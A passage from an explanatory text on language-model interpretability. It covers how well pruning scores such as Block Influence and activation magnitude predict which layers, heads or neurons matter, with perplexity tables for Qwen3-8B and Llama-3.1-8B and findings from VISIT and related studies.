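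Removing about 27% of Llama 2 7B lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for summarizing news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.67. Layers that seem dispensable on one task can be essential for another, so a single score can't measure what a layer contributes in general.

Men and colleagues also tried ranking layers by the length of the stream vector. This ranking did well on MMLU but gave relatively poor perplexity. A score based on the length of a layer's output relative to the resulting stream came much closer to Block Influence. Measuring what a layer adds or changes was therefore more useful than measuring the length of the whole stream vector.

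*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested Block Influence on newer models. The table shows how much perplexity on Wikipedia text rose after removing layers chosen by Block Influence, at random, or by the best method that measured changes in the model's output.

| Model | Layers removed | Block Influence | Random | Best output-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 2.5% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 20.3% | 17.2% | 10.2% |
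| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 259.8% | Not reported | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.1% | 20.2% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 489.5% | 40.4% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 764.7% | 142.1% | 57.2% |

Block Influence chose the best single layer in Qwen but did worse than random selection in every comparison on Llama. There it selected layers 2 to 6, although Men and colleagues had found that early layers tend to be critical in Llama 2. A small change in direction early on can affect everything that follows, and the score doesn't account for this. Each random figure comes from one selection of layers, and the evaluation used only about 5,000 words. A repeat run with five layers removed from Qwen gave 137.7% instead of 259.8%, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but even the lower figure is three times the best method's.

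Scores for single layers also become less reliable as one removes more layers. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that removing layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17.0%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%. The scores can change too. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes a block whose relevance score on one dataset was low at first, but rose enough after earlier blocks were removed to keep it off the list for removal. Recalculating the scores after each removal addresses this problem but still doesn't measure sensitivity.

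A high activation level can even indicate that a component is dispensable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads that give a lot of attention to the start token left accuracy close to normal. Removing heads that give it little attention had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. This pattern was reliable in deeper layers but varied by model in the first layers. It fits the explanation that attention sinks absorb surplus attention.

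### Size as a first screen

*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses the term "magnitude analysis" for the common practice of scoring components by size. Researchers calculate the length of each vector, its largest entry or how often a component is active, and keep the highest-scoring components. For example, they may look for neurons that are more active on texts in one style than another and then switch them off. The calculation requires no extra training or gradients, so it is practical for very large models.

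The survey recommends magnitude analysis only as a "first-pass" screen before causal tests. A later layer may cancel a large activation, and relevant components may stay inactive if the sample texts don't elicit the behaviour. The screen can also miss small activations that have large effects. In the three-component example, keeping the two largest activations would discard C, and later tests of A and B would not reveal the mistake. Testing a random sample of the discarded components would show how often this happens.

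*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) uses this kind of screen to draw the computation of GPT-2 models as a flow graph. To keep the graph readable, it shows only the highest-scoring connections at each step, such as the largest attention weights or neuron activations. Katz and Belinkov say they assume that the most active neurons have more influence on the output. They acknowledge that less active neurons may also matter, that leaving them out could be misleading, and that they did no causal tests.

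Some of their results support the assumption. For the sentence about Mary and John, the graph showed a head in layer 10 lowering the score of "Mary", as earlier interventions had found. In GPT-2 Medium, they converted the heads' output vectors into the words each vector would favour. Only the few heads with the longest vectors in a block favoured many of the same words as the block's total output. This is expected when vectors add directly to the same sum, because the longest usually dominate. Size is therefore easier to interpret among heads in one block than between distant layers.

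Activation size was a poor guide for other neurons. In each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium, at least one neuron ranked among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85% of the time. Several of these neurons write unusually long vectors that don't strongly favour any particular words. Katz and Belinkov suggest that these neurons barely change the final prediction and may act as a constant bias. A graph of the strongest activations would tend to include them for almost any text, even if they carry little information about it.

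Extreme activations can still help identify the type of text a model is processing. In an experiment with ten subjects and twelve attributes, such as being in Japanese or in capital letters, a classifier compared the distribution of values in the residual stream with those for known types of text. In Pythia-1b and three sizes of GPT-2, using only values from the tails of the distribution improved the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes. The method failed almost entirely in two smaller Pythia models. The classifier ignored which dimension each value came from, so the sizes alone carried some information about the text. The experiment didn't test whether any later block used those values, so it is evidence only about what the activations contain.
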